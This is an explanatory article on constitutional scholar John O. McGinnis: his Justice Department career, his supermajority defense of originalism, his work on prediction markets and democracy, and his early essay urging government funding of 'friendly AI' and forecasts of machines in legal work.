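# John O. McGinnis: His Career in Constitutional Law and His Writing on AI

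## Who is John O. McGinnis, and what posts has he held?

John O. McGinnis is an American scholar of constitutional law who holds the George C. Dix chair at Northwestern University's law school in Chicago. Lawyers know him mainly for his defense of originalism, the view that a constitutional provision keeps the meaning it had at its adoption. People interested in AI policy read him for one early essay, *Accelerating AI* (2010), in which he argued that the United States should fund research into "friendly AI" instead of banning or heavily regulating the field.

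He used "friendly AI" to mean AI with human-like abilities that will not decide on its own to harm humans. Few law professors had written about AI by then, and he remarked on this in a footnote to the essay. He singled out only one article there, Lawrence Solum's 1992 piece on whether an AI could serve as a trustee.

### Education and first jobs

According to his official Northwestern Law biography, *John O. McGinnis*, McGinnis graduated from Harvard College, took a master's degree in philosophy and theology at Balliol College, Oxford, and then returned to Harvard for law school, where he was an editor of the Harvard Law Review. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with technological threats to human survival, gives the dates in its profile, *Professor John O. McGinnis*. He finished at Harvard College in 1978 with a degree in classical languages, at Oxford in 1980 and at Harvard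 Law School in 1983. None of the three degrees is in science or computing, although he later wrote about AI.

McGinnis clerked on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit from 1983 to 1984. A clerk is a junior lawyer who researches cases and helps draft opinions for a judge. The court hears many of the important challenges to federal agencies, so a year there is a natural start to a career in government law. Neither Northwestern nor the Lifeboat Foundation names the judge.

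McGinnis was also a litigation associate at Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm. That job is harder to date, and it doesn't appear in Northwestern's biography. He was in government service by 1985, so if he joined the firm straight after his clerkship, he cannot have stayed much more than a year.

### The Office of Legal Counsel

He spent his government career in the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office that gives the president and federal agencies legal advice, including on what the Constitution allows. The Judiciary Act of 1789 authorized the attorney general to answer questions of law from the president and the heads of departments, and the attorney general now delegates much of this work to OLC. According to the foreword to its volume of opinions for 1988 (Office of Legal Counsel, 1996), the office prepares the attorney general's formal opinions, gives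 its own opinions to agencies and other parts of the Justice Department, and helps the attorney general advise the president. It serves only the executive branch, and its *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005) rules out advice to Congress, the courts, foreign governments and private parties. Agencies generally treat its opinions as binding, so the office often settles legal disputes that never reach a judge.

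An opinion from January 2, 1987 illustrates the work of the Office of Legal Counsel. Congress had passed a law directing the president to help Haiti recover money that its former ruler, Jean-Claude Duvalier, had allegedly stolen. Haiti was already suing in Florida and New York, but it could not afford the bonds that courts might require before freezing the property. The Treasury Department thought the president could satisfy the law by investigating what other assets Duvalier held in the United States. The office disagreed because Congress had noted Haiti's inability to post bond in the statute's findings, and the only speech in Congress explaining the provision mentioned freezing the assets. It concluded that the president had to freeze the assets in litigation if they would otherwise disappear, but had no duty to freeze the rest. McGinnis was in the office at the time, but it is unknown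 whether he worked on this opinion.

An assistant attorney general runs the OLC and has a handful of deputy assistant attorneys general. Staff lawyers called attorney-advisers work under the deputies and do most of the research and drafting. The deputies supervise the drafting, deal with the agencies that want advice, and send out some of the answers under their own names.

Northwestern Law says McGinnis was a deputy at the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) from 1987 to 1991, and other accounts say he worked there from 1985 to 1991. The office's staff lists show that both are right. Its volumes of opinions for 1985 and 1986 list him as an attorney-adviser, and the 1987 volume lists him as both an attorney-adviser and a deputy. He must have been promoted that year, after about two years as a staff lawyer.

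Several of his colleagues became prominent. Samuel Alito, now a Supreme Court justice, was a fellow deputy in 1987. William Barr, who later served twice as attorney general, led the office for part of 1989. The Office of Legal Counsel (1996) lists McGinnis as one of three deputies that year. Michael Rappaport, an attorney-adviser in 1987 and 1988, later wrote *Originalism and the Good Constitution* (2013) with McGinnis. The staff was not uniformly conservative, at least at the start. Harold Koh, an attorney-adviser in 1985, became the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama.

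At least five letters and memoranda from McGinnis's time as deputy are public under his name. The Office of Legal Counsel's *OLC FOIA Electronic Reading Room 2* lists them among papers requested under the Freedom of Information Act.

| Date | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 25, 1988 | State Department | Citizenship in the Northern Mariana Islands, a U.S. territory in the Pacific |
| May 16, 1988 | John Bolton, head of the Justice Department's Civil Division | Whether illegal aliens count when the states divide up seats in the House |
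| July 24, 1989 | Margaret Love, Justice Department | Use of the National Guard to support drug enforcement agencies |
| August 29, 1990 | Office of Navajo and Hopi Indian Relocation | Whether that office is independent or part of the Interior Department |
| August 19, 1991 | Interior Department | Whether federal law enforcement duties can constitutionally go to state officials |

The OLC did not select these working papers for its published volumes, and it cautions that some papers in the collection may not reflect its current views. They still give a fair picture of the questions sent to a deputy, most of which are structural questions about what each government, or part of a government, may do.

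The memorandum to Bolton, the Office of Legal Counsel's *The Application of the Apportionment Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment* (1988), deals with the most contested of these questions. After each ten-year census, the 435 seats in the House of Representatives are divided among the states by population. The Fourteenth Amendment bases the count on the "persons in each State", and the question was whether those words cover only lawful residents. McGinnis reviewed the constitutional provisions and their legislative history and concluded that the census count used to allocate seats must include illegal aliens.

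The dispute returned 32 years later, when President Trump announced in a memorandum of July 21, 2020, that he would leave undocumented immigrants out of the figures he reported to Congress for apportioning House seats. Lederman (2020) pointed out in *Trump's Memorandum on Not Counting Undocumented Immigrants* that this did not change how the census was conducted. McGinnis's memorandum, written under President Reagan, had taken the opposite position from Trump's. An OLC memorandum sets out a legal position for the government, so it is poor evidence of the policy its author preferred. It is somewhat better evidence of how McGinnis worked, which was to start from the text and its drafting history and accept a result that a later Republican president would reject.

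The National Guard memorandum dates from the drug war of the late 1980s. The Posse Comitatus Act, a law of 1878, keeps the federal military out of most civilian policing, but the Guard normally answers to state governors and only sometimes to the president. *Use of the National Guard To Support Drug Enforcement Agencies* (1989), from the Office of Legal Counsel, confirmed that the Act restricts the Guard only when it is in federal service, not when it acts as a state militia. McGinnis had been dealing with the subject since at least that spring. In a footnote to an April 1989 opinion on the District of Columbia's Guard, the Office cited a letter to him from a Defense Department official as its source for the fact that the District's plan would not call its Guard into federal service. Collecting such facts from other departments was evidently a good part of a deputy's job.

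### Teaching

McGinnis moved from government to teaching, but Northwestern Law's biography does not give the year he arrived or any earlier academic post. He was on a law faculty by 1997, when he won a prize reserved for young faculty members. The school was probably the Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law in New York, but the biographies from Northwestern, the Lifeboat Foundation and the Federalist Society do not mention it. The school, his rank and his years there need confirmation from another source.

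McGinnis has held two endowed chairs at Northwestern. The author's note to *Accelerating AI* lists him as the Stanford Clinton Sr. Professor of Law, and he is now the George C. Dix Professor in Constitutional Law. The essay's footnotes cite web pages visited on March 29, 2010, so he still held the first chair that spring and changed chairs later. Northwestern's biography doesn't give the date.

Northwestern lists McGinnis's teaching fields as constitutional law, international law, international trade, antitrust, and law and technology. In 2002 he wrote about the Supreme Court under Chief Justice William Rehnquist for the California Law Review, and in 2007 he and Ilya Somin wrote for the Stanford Law Review about whether international law should be part of American law. By 2010 he was also teaching a seminar called Law and Accelerating Technology with another law professor, Michael Abramowicz.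 He published *Accelerating Democracy*, a book on related themes, in 2013.

### Awards and public roles

The 1997 prize was the Paul M. Bator Award of the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, judges, scholars and law students founded in 1982. The Federalist Society's *Annual Report 2023* describes it as a forum for legal experts with opposing views and reports thousands of events nationwide that year. The Society takes no official position on law or policy. Its influence comes mostly from its network, from which Republican presidents have chosen many of their nominees to the federal courts. It has also done more than any other organization to give originalists a place to meet and argue.

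The Paul M. Bator Award was named for a scholar of the federal courts who taught for many years at Harvard Law School, including part of the time McGinnis studied there. The Federalist Society gave it to academics under 40 for their scholarship and teaching, and also looked for concern for students and a significant public impact. The Society's *Paul M. Bator Award Recipients* lists McGinnis along with Randy Barnett, Akhil Amar, Eugene Volokh and John Yoo, who are all well-known constitutional scholars. So by his late thirties he had a solid reputation in this part of the legal academy, more than a decade before he published on AI.

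McGinnis has stayed close to the Federalist Society. Its page on him lists talks to student chapters at the University of Virginia and Brigham Young University, along with teaching videos on originalism and precedent. The page carries a notice that a listing implies no endorsement or other relationship, but a guest profile from the radio station KCRW, *John McGinnis*, identifies him as a member.

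That short profile is also the main evidence for his one known role with a politician, as a member of Senator John McCain's Advisory Committee on the Judiciary. The profile has no date. The most likely setting is McCain's 2008 presidential campaign, since a candidate has reason to consult lawyers about the judges he would appoint. There is no record of what McGinnis advised or how much the committee did.

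McGinnis's work on trade led the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative to put him on the standing roster of candidates for World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute panels. The WTO appoints these small panels of experts case by case to settle disputes between member countries, and governments propose names for the roster. Northwestern Law says the panelists "may be called upon" to hear cases, which does not mean that McGinnis has heard any. He has also served on the national advisory committee for the labor agreement that accompanied the North American Free Trade Agreement and testified before Congress about ten times.

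The Lifeboat Foundation lists McGinnis on its advisory board, the only one of these affiliations directly linked to technological risk. The listing doesn't show any work he did for the organization, so it is best read as a sign of interest.

McGinnis writes for general readers mostly in conservative and libertarian magazines. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank that favors free markets, lists him as a contributing editor on its page *John O. McGinnis*. He holds the same title at Law & Liberty, an online magazine of law and political thought, according to The Daily Economy's *John O. McGinnis*. Some of his later writing on AI has appeared in Law & Liberty, whose readers already share much of his suspicion of regulation.

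## What has he argued about the Constitution and democracy?

McGinnis's best-known contribution to constitutional theory is a new argument for originalism. He and Michael Rappaport, his former colleague at the Office of Legal Counsel, argue that following the Constitution's original meaning produces better results for people alive today. Earlier originalists mostly argued that fidelity to law requires judges to follow the original meaning, or that doing so stops them from imposing their own views. McGinnis and Rappaport sketched their case in a short 2007 essay, *A Pragmatic Defense of Originalism*, and developed it at length in *Originalism and the Good Constitution* (2013).

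### The supermajority argument

McGinnis and Rappaport's argument starts from entrenchment, which means making a law hard to repeal and giving it priority over ordinary legislation. Entrenching a good law can protect rights and fix a stable framework for government, but entrenching a bad one does lasting harm because ordinary politics cannot undo it. A country therefore needs a reliable way to choose what to entrench, and they think the best available is a strict supermajority rule. Most of the U.S. Constitution passed under such rules. The people who voted for its provisions judged them by what the words meant at the time, so a judge who enforces a different meaning is enforcing something the supermajority did not approve.

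Article V of the Constitution sets the rules for amendments. In the usual route, two-thirds of both houses of Congress propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, ratify it. Two-thirds of the states can also call for a convention to propose one. The original Constitution took effect under Article VII, which required ratification by nine of the thirteen states.

One reason to expect supermajority rules to select good provisions is that they help preserve loyalty to the system. If a narrow majority entrenches a divisive rule, a large minority has to live under something it hates and cannot repeal, and it may turn against the whole system. Supermajority rules also make it harder for parties to entrench things they themselves think unwise. In an example from the 2007 essay, one party entrenches low taxes only to stop the other from entrenching new entitlements, although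 both think the nation would be better off with neither. A two-thirds rule usually prevents this because neither party has enough votes to entrench its provision alone.

Another reason, McGinnis and Rappaport write in a summary of the book for the Federalist Society, is that a supermajority rule creates a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing rules without knowing your own place in society. A provision that is hard to repeal will outlast the circumstances of the people who vote on it. Because they cannot be sure where they or their children will stand by then, they have some reason to protect whoever turns out to be weak. McGinnis and Rappaport give the example of freedom of religion for everyone.

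According to *Countersupermajoritarianism*, a review by Bloom and Tebbe (2015), the book also draws on the Condorcet jury theorem. Under the theorem, a larger group is more likely to choose the correct one of two options if its members judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. Bloom and Tebbe doubt that this carries over to constitutions, where there are often more than two options and no agreed correct one. The theorem is also about the size of the group, so it does little to show that a large group should require a two-thirds vote instead of a simple majority.

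McGinnis and Rappaport claim only that the process is likely to produce good provisions. They compare it to a criminal trial, which sometimes convicts the wrong person but is still the best method anyone has found. Randy Barnett goes further and defends originalism by arguing that the original Constitution leads to just results. McGinnis and Rappaport object that people in a diverse country disagree about justice, so a constitution has to rest partly on compromise.

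They have accepted some unwelcome results of this view. In an online forum on the book, the scholar Ralph Rossum criticized the Sixteenth and Seventeenth Amendments, which permit a federal income tax and have voters elect senators directly. In their reply, *The Good Constitution and The Sixteenth and Seventeenth Amendments*, they conceded that these were "not our favorite parts of the Constitution" but defended them. They argued that state legislatures had often deadlocked over choosing senators, that the tariffs that funded the government before the income tax were costly, and that both amendments had broad support at the time and still do.

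### A test with 100 voters

To see what a supermajority rule can and cannot do, suppose 100 people vote on three measures, and each person votes for the measures that benefit them.

| Measure | Winners | Losers | Net effect | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 gain 1 each | 49 lose 2 each | 51 − 98 = −47 | Passes | Fails |
| B | 67 gain 1 each | 33 lose 3 each | 67 − 99 = −32 | Passes | Passes |
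| C | 60 gain 3 each | 40 lose 1 each | 180 − 40 = +140 | Passes | Fails |

Measure A supports McGinnis's argument because it does more harm than good and only the stricter rule stops it. Measure B is also harmful, but it passes even under the stricter rule because the harm falls heavily on a small group. A harmful measure can pass with 51 votes if each loser loses slightly more than each winner gains. With 67 votes, the loss per person has to be about twice the gain, and with 75 votes, three times. A higher threshold therefore blocks more harmful measures, but short of unanimity some will always pass. The stricter rule also blocks Measure C, which would do a lot of good.

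Law and McGowan (2007), in *There Is Nothing Pragmatic About Originalism*, gave a historical version of measure B. If three-quarters of a society are free and one-quarter are slaves, a supermajority can support slavery although the slaves lose far more than everyone else gains. Even if the slaves could vote, they could not block it at a three-quarters threshold. The veil of ignorance doesn't help much either, because free citizens who are sure their own children will never be slaves have no selfish reason to vote against slavery.

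Vote trading weakens the filter further. Law and McGowan imagine three regions of equal size. One wants tariffs and opposes slavery, another wants slavery and opposes tariffs, and the third opposes both. Two-thirds of the people oppose each policy, but the first two regions can trade votes and entrench both with a two-thirds majority.

### From a good process to original meaning

Even if the process does produce good provisions, it doesn't follow that judges should read them as originalists. Ethan Leib made this point early, in *Why Supermajoritarianism Does Not Illuminate the Interpretive Debate between Originalists and Non-Originalists* (2007), a reply to the 2007 essay in Northwestern's law review. He argued that a supermajority's agreement on a text does not justify originalism without much more argument. He also denied that stricter voting rules generally produce better provisions.

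McGinnis and Rappaport answer that voters weigh the costs and benefits of a provision as they understand it, so their judgment no longer applies if the meaning later changes. They add that judges are badly placed to do better, because the Supreme Court is a few elite lawyers who work in Washington and decide by majority vote. Its new doctrines therefore lack both the breadth and the consensus that made the original provisions trustworthy.

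This reasoning leads them to their own version of the theory, original methods originalism. They argue that voters in 1788 had expectations about both what the Constitution's words meant and how courts would read them, so modern judges should use the interpretive rules that the enactors would have used. They compare using other rules to decoding a message with a different code from the one its author used.

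McGinnis and Rappaport argue against a rival school that includes Barnett and Jack Balkin of Yale. These scholars think the original meaning of a vague phrase such as "equal protection" sometimes doesn't settle a question, and that judges must then rely on principles from elsewhere, a step they call "construction". McGinnis and Rappaport say they find no support for this step at the founding. In their view, lawyers of the time resolved vague language by looking at history, structure, purpose and intent, and a judge today should do the same and pick the better-supported reading, even if the margin is small.

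The theory depends on the founding generation having agreed on how to read a constitution. Lash (2014), a fellow originalist who admires much of the book, argues in his review, *Originalism All the Way Down?*, that no such agreement existed. Article III gives federal courts power over controversies "between a State and citizens of another State". On a liberal reading, these words let a citizen sue another state for money, while a strict reading requires the state's consent. Leading supporters of the Constitution promised the ratifying conventions that the strict reading would hold, but in *Chisholm v. Georgia* (1793) the Supreme Court adopted the liberal one by four votes to one. The states quickly ratified the Eleventh Amendment to reverse the decision, and lawyers then disagreed about whether the amendment had changed or restored the original meaning.

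In the book, McGinnis and Rappaport answer that the enactors would have assumed that the usual rules for legal documents applied, including those of the English common law and the existing state constitutions. Lash replies that Americans were revising the common law, and that the Constitution's supporters insisted it needed different rules from the state constitutions. Lash has the stronger argument. McGinnis and Rappaport can fairly say that the founders shared some methods, and that these narrow a judge's choices. But it is much harder to show that a supermajority agreed on one method for each disputed clause, and without that agreement the judge chooses the method.

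Precedent raises a different problem, since many Supreme Court decisions depart from the original meaning and the country has relied on them for decades. Under the approach set out in the book's two chapters on precedent, judges would keep such a decision if overruling it would cause enormous harm, or if it has gained support as wide as an amendment would need. Both exceptions are sensible, but the second is awkward for the theory. As Bloom and Tebbe point out, it gives legal weight to a consensus formed outside Article V, which the book elsewhere treats as the only proper way to change the Constitution.

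### Who could not vote at the founding

The founding electorate left out women, most Black Americans and many men without property. McGinnis and Rappaport call the exclusion of African Americans and women a defect in the process. Under their theory, this matters because a supermajority of a restricted electorate can entrench provisions that harm the people left out. When the law professor Richard Epstein cited the Fugitive Slave Clause as proof that supermajorities do evil, they replied in *Original Methods Originalism Best Defends the Classical Liberal Constitution* that the clause came from excluding African Americans. On their account, the Thirteenth, Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments later corrected the worst results of that exclusion, and the Nineteenth did the same for women.

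Law and McGowan still object that nobody ever asked Black Americans or women to ratify the rest of the document. McGinnis and Rappaport respond that no one can work out what subtler changes a full electorate would have made, and that letting judges guess would unravel the Constitution. That is a good reason for judges not to rewrite the text, but it gives less support to the claim that the text is good, which the theory is meant to show.

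Scholars still dispute whether the amendments that cured the defect were ratified as Article V requires, because southern states ratified them under pressure from Congress after losing the Civil War. The book relies on Akhil Amar's view that Congress could properly leave the southern states out of the ratification count. Lash finds it disappointing that the book cites only one side of that debate when so much of its case depends on the outcome.

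The Constitution needed ratification by nine of thirteen states, which is a supermajority, but each state's convention decided by simple majority. Massachusetts ratified by 187 votes to 168 and New York by 30 to 27. Law and McGowan calculated that under the same formula today, 35 small states could ratify a constitution with the support of less than 17 percent of the nation's voters. In *Originalism and Supermajoritarianism* (2007), McGinnis and Rappaport had already answered a similar point from Leib. They said that a majority vote at one stage does not turn the whole system into majority rule, and that nine states is still a stricter test than seven. But the stricter test does not guarantee broad support among the people who live under the constitution.

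### Good changes that never pass

A rule that blocks bad changes also blocks good ones, as measure C did. Bloom and Tebbe discuss this in terms of neutrality, the principle that a voting rule should treat all outcomes equally. Supermajority rules favor existing law, and so the people who benefit from it. Even Justice Scalia, a leading originalist, said that amending the Constitution should be hard but "not that hard".

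McGinnis and Rappaport reply that every generation has the same power to amend, so the dead do not rule the living any more than the living will rule their descendants. They also blame the Supreme Court for the rarity of amendments, because movements that can win in court have no reason to seek the wide agreement that Article V demands. They call the amendments that were never adopted as a result "Lost Amendments". According to Lash, they claim in the book that if courts had been originalist from the beginning, Congress would have gained an express power to regulate the national economy, and the Constitution would now contain an express right to sexual equality.

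Franklin Roosevelt's presidency offers evidence on both sides of whether the Constitution is too hard to amend. In 1936 he won over 60 percent of the vote and carried all but two states, and his party held about three-quarters of Congress. The Court had been striking down his economic program. Law and McGowan note that he still thought an amendment too difficult and tried to add friendly justices to the Court instead. The process looks too hard if even a president that popular would not attempt it. But the Court soon changed course and removed the need for an amendment, which is how McGinnis thinks amendments get lost.

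Segregation is a harder test. Law and McGowan doubt that a national supermajority in 1954 would have chosen the rule of *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended legal segregation in public schools. The book argues that no new amendment was needed, because the Fourteenth Amendment already forbade segregation and the Court had misread it in 1896. Some originalists agree, but the meaning of the clause the book relies on is disputed.

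### International law and world trade

In *Should International Law Be Part of Our Law?* (2007), McGinnis and Ilya Somin argued that American courts should not treat international norms as binding unless the political branches have adopted them. Much of customary international law grows out of the practice of governments, some of them dictatorships, and the writings of judges and professors, and voters have little control over any of these. McGinnis makes a similar objection to judges who update the Constitution, though for international norms he would accept ordinary democratic approval.

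*The World Trade Constitution*, which McGinnis wrote with Mark Movsesian for the Harvard Law Review in 2000, argues that the World Trade Organization helps democracy at home. A protected industry gains a lot from a tariff and lobbies hard for it, while the cost is spread over millions of consumers who barely notice. Trade commitments make that lobbying less likely to succeed. McGinnis and Movsesian wanted the organization only to police discrimination against foreign goods. They opposed giving it power to write labor and environmental standards, because interest groups could capture that power.

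### *Why Democracy Needs the Rich*

In his latest book, *Why Democracy Needs the Rich*, McGinnis (2026) argues that wealthy people improve democracy as well as the economy. It is the least technical of his books and has drawn the angriest response. He had been developing the idea since at least 2019, when he noted in an article, *The Very Rich Do Not Threaten Democracy*, that the rich are a tiny minority with one vote each. The book grew out of a 2021 essay in City Journal.

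McGinnis's central claim is that rich people balance the influence of journalists, academics, entertainers and government officials. Those groups have far more influence than ordinary voters, and he thinks their views are too much alike. Rich people have the money and independence to challenge them, and he believes their opinions are more varied. He also thinks rich people know more than most people about the likely effects of policy. Most people have little reason to study the issues because a single vote almost never decides an election, whereas investors and business owners make their living by predicting consequences.

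Timothy Noah reviewed the book for The New Republic under the title *A Ridiculous New Book Says We Don't Love the Rich Enough*. He first points out an error in the book's second sentence, where McGinnis says Senator Bernie Sanders called every billionaire a "policy failure". Sanders said "Billionaires should not exist." Munger's more sympathetic review, also titled *Why Democracy Needs the Rich*, attributes the "policy failure" remark to Sanders too. Noah then turns to inequality. The United States had 129 billionaires three decades ago and has nearly 2,000 now. Their combined wealth has grown ninefold since the start of the century, while that of the poorer half of the country has doubled.

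McGinnis's defense is that fortunes have grown along with the nation. John D. Rockefeller's wealth equaled about 1.5 percent of the American economy in his day, and Elon Musk's equals about 1.6 percent now. Noah objects that the economy is more than 30 times larger, so Musk cannot have contributed as much as he has taken. This objection concerns whether Musk deserves his fortune and does not refute the comparison. But the comparison covers only one man in each period, so it is weak evidence about the influence of the rich as a group.

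Noah's criticism is stronger on diversity of opinion. He cites a Washington Post survey of the 100 richest Americans, which found that more than 80 percent of their political money in 2024 went to Republicans. Musk alone gave over $291 million. A few huge donors can dominate a total like that, so it doesn't prove that most rich people think alike. But their money heavily favored one party in that election, and money is the main way they have more influence than other voters. Their gifts to universities, charities and magazines might be more evenly divided, which would strengthen McGinnis's case.

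### A common concern

Throughout this work, McGinnis asks which institutions lead a large group of people to good decisions. He seldom defends a result on its merits alone. He asks who made the decision, what incentives they had and who could check them. *Accelerating Democracy* (2013) examines information technology in the same way. He also returns often to the danger of a small group making rules for everyone else, whether it consists of judges, international lawyers, protected industries or officials.

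His standard for a good process shifts, however. In his constitutional theory, he values wide participation and faults the Supreme Court for coming from a narrow class. *Why Democracy Needs the Rich* defends the extra influence of an even narrower class, partly because ordinary voters are poorly informed. McGinnis could reconcile the two positions by arguing that justices can bind the country by five votes to four, while a rich person still has to persuade voters or politicians who are also hearing from others. This argument works only if rich people disagree among themselves and others can afford to compete with them.

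## How did a constitutional lawyer come to write about technology?

McGinnis has given no known account of why he began writing about technology, so his reasons have to be inferred from what he published and taught. He was using science to think about politics well before he wrote about computers. His 1997 law journal article, "The Human Constitution and Constitutive Law", dealt in part with the evolutionary drive to preserve and spread one's genes. That December, National Review ran his cover story, "The Origin of Conservatism", which used evolutionary theory to argue that flawed human beings need conservative politics. The magazine also printed replies from critics.

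McGinnis returned to evolution in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He wrote that animals put themselves and their relatives first because the ones that did so were more likely to pass on their genes, and he cited his 1997 article in support. He had earlier used this idea to explain why people need restraint, but here he used it as a reason to worry less about AI. A machine does not have that evolutionary history, so he saw no reason to assume it would want power.

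Another footnote cites his 2007 article with Ilya Somin on international law. McGinnis used it to support the claim that the United States gains more from world peace than other countries do, and so has a reason to pay for it. From this he argued that the whole world would lose if the United States gave up AI research. The two footnotes show that he came to AI with settled views about human nature and American power, but they cannot show what first drew him to it, because scholars often cite their own older work.

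A better clue is in the essay's opening note, where McGinnis thanks Michael Abramowicz for their discussions in the seminar they taught together. Abramowicz had already written *Predictocracy*, a book about prediction markets, and introduced it to readers of the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, in *An Intro to Prediction Markets and the Liquidity Problem* (2008). Prediction markets are also the most important proposal in McGinnis's own book, which he later promoted on the same blog. Abramowicz therefore probably influenced him, though McGinnis also drew heavily on the economist Robin Hanson.

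### *Accelerating Democracy*

McGinnis's book *Accelerating Democracy* (2013) starts from the claim that technology now changes faster than governments learn. In an article of the same name summarizing the book for the magazine Ripon Forum, he wrote, "A society's capacity for learning must match its capacity for change." Governments need to make quick, well-informed decisions about new weapons, new industries and the loss of jobs to machines. The computing power that causes these problems can also help governments predict the effects of their policies.

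He mainly has in mind what political scientists call valence issues, where nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as better schools or faster growth, but people disagree about how to get it. Better information should help most on these issues.

Prediction markets are his favorite tool. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. When Abramowicz wrote his post in January 2008, a contract on Senator John McCain winning the Republican nomination cost about 58 cents on the dollar, which implied a chance of roughly 58 percent. A trader who thought the real chance was 70 percent had a reason to buy, which would push the price up. The price therefore combines what many people know, and traders who are wrong lose money.

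McGinnis's main example is the 2012 presidential election. The University of Iowa ran a market in which contracts paid according to each candidate's share of the vote. The day before the election, its prices were closer than the Real Clear Politics polling average to the final vote shares of both Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. This is evidence for the market, but it comes from only one election, and forecasting the next day's vote is much easier than forecasting the effects of a law over several years.

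McGinnis wanted to extend the method to legislation. Suppose one contract pays according to economic growth if a bill passes, and another pays according to growth if it fails. Traders get their money back on the contract whose condition isn't met. If prices imply growth of 2.5 percent with the bill and 2 percent without it, traders seem to think the bill would add half a percentage point. He proposed that Congress legalize markets with a real policy purpose and put important bills online ten days before a vote, so that traders and outside experts could study them.

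But the gap between the two prices may not measure the bill's effect. Congress is more likely to pass a stimulus in a slump, so traders may expect low growth if the bill passes even when they think it would help. Anyone using the prices to guide a vote would have to correct for this first.

The other tools are simpler:

- **Policy experiments.** An agency unsure whether a safety rule protects workers could impose it on some companies at random and compare injuries. States and school districts that try different policies provide similar evidence, though less cleanly, because they also differ in other ways.
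- **Dispersed media.** Blogs and social media let specialists outside the large news organizations challenge claims about policy. McGinnis wanted bloggers to have some of the legal protections that older media have, and he opposed campaign finance laws that limit what voters hear.
- **AI.** He expected it to find patterns in social data that people miss and to warn of dangers early. In the book he repeated his 2010 call for government support of friendly AI.

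He presented the program as a way to decentralize government. In Law & Liberty's *Creating a More Decentralized and Market Driven Democracy*, which he wrote for the paperback edition, he complained that government impeded prediction markets "at every turn". Futrelle (2026), in *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*, reports that trading passed $20 billion in January 2026, up from $1.2 billion a month about a year earlier. But people use the markets to bet on things like sports and the bridesmaids at Taylor Swift's wedding, which is very different from comparing education policies. The boom suggests that policy markets might need the modest subsidies McGinnis had proposed, because most traders would rather bet on something entertaining.

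Farmer and Goldenberg (2026) raise a more serious worry in *Special interests are moving into prediction markets, and it's a problem*. They argue that institutional investors will distort prices by hedging and betting strategically, whereas McGinnis's case depends on traders betting what they believe. For example, a company that would lose money if a bill passed might buy contracts on its passage as insurance, pushing the price above the bill's real chances.

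### What reviewers made of the book

The reviews were respectful. In her *Book review* for the London School of Economics, Alonso (2013) credited McGinnis with "ingenious measures", whether or not readers accept them. In *Achieving Democracy with Technological Change*, Law & Liberty's reviewer considered the long discussion of prediction markets an important contribution but noted that many of the other proposals were "remarkably low-tech". These include term limits, partly to bring in younger lawmakers who understand technology, and independent commissions to draw electoral districts.

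This reviewer's main complaint, which came from McGinnis's own side of politics, was that he accepted big government as permanent and did not ask whether new technology might let a smaller one do the job. The reviewer also doubted that valence issues stay separate, since most people want both good schools and low taxes, and politics begins when those goals conflict. This second objection is valid but limited. A prediction market might forecast how much a program will raise test scores and what it will cost, but voters still have to decide whether the gain is worth the money. McGinnis had partly conceded the point in 2010, when he wrote that AI would not end ideological battles over how to interpret data.

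Zachary David's *Technologies of Future Governments and Electorates* (2013) is the most detailed review of the book's treatment of AI. David, who worked in data analysis and algorithmic trading, called the book a great primer and the AI chapter its biggest weakness. He thought McGinnis had relied on one small community around the Singularity Institute, the organization behind the term "friendly AI". He also thought McGinnis had ignored machine learning, in which computers learn from data to solve well-defined problems. The institute's researchers worked mostly on mathematical logic, so David did not expect them to produce anything useful for government for decades.

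David suspected, in a footnote, that McGinnis was using "friendly AI" more loosely than the institute did. The 2010 essay supports that suspicion, because McGinnis said he was setting aside any detailed program and defining the term by its goal, so his proposal could have covered many kinds of research. David's larger point has held up well, because machine learning did produce the useful tools. But machine learning also produced today's most capable general systems, so David's contrast between safe, practical machine learning and distant, dangerous strong AI no longer holds.

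McGinnis's preference for decentralized systems also led him to write about cryptocurrency. In 2017 he and the lawyer Kyle Roche wrote a paper and a Wall Street Journal article on the strengths of Bitcoin, including its resistance to government control.

### Machines and lawyers

In 2014 McGinnis turned to his own profession in *Machines v. Lawyers*, an article in City Journal. He recalled that as a young litigator he had spent much of his time going through documents to find the ones an opponent had requested, a job that software was beginning to take over. He also recalled that he used to beat computers at chess but could no longer beat his phone.

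He developed the argument with Russell Pearce, a professor of legal ethics at Fordham University. McGinnis and Pearce (2014) argued in *The Great Disruption* that machines would enter five areas of legal work and that the profession's rules could not keep them out. Most of their forecasts had dates and can therefore be checked.

| Task | What machines would do | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery (finding documents relevant to a case) | Sort documents in most large cases | By about 2024 |
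| Legal search | Find precedents by concept and judge their strength | 2024–2029 |
| Business documents | Write the first draft of most of them | 2024–2029 |
| Briefs and memos | Write rough drafts | By about 2029 |
| Predicting outcomes | Spread beyond patent and Supreme Court cases | By about 2024 |

They expected machines to take another decade or two to produce finished briefs, even in a limited range of cases. McGinnis was more cautious about business documents in City Journal, where he estimated that machines would need two decades.

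Discovery was furthest along. Lawyers review a sample of the documents, and software uses their choices to score the rest. In an early test of prediction, a fairly simple statistical model forecast one term of Supreme Court decisions more accurately than a group of legal experts.

The predicted timing rested largely on the growth of computing power. McGinnis and Pearce noted that if computing power doubles every two years, it grows more than thirtyfold in a decade. Small changes in the doubling rate greatly change such estimates. McGinnis wrote in City Journal that computers could be a million times more powerful in 30 years, which requires a doubling every 18 months. Doubling every two years would make them about 33,000 times more powerful. The dates were always partly guesswork, because more computing power does not translate directly into skill at drafting a contract.

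McGinnis and Pearce thought the best lawyers would gain, because clients could identify them more easily and they could serve more clients with fewer assistants. Specialists in new and fast-changing law would be fairly safe, since machines would have few past cases to learn from. Courtroom advocates and lawyers who win a client's trust would also be fairly safe, although better predictions would lead more parties to settle before trial. What they called journeyman lawyers, who write routine wills and standard contracts, would lose out. People who could not afford a lawyer would benefit from lower prices.

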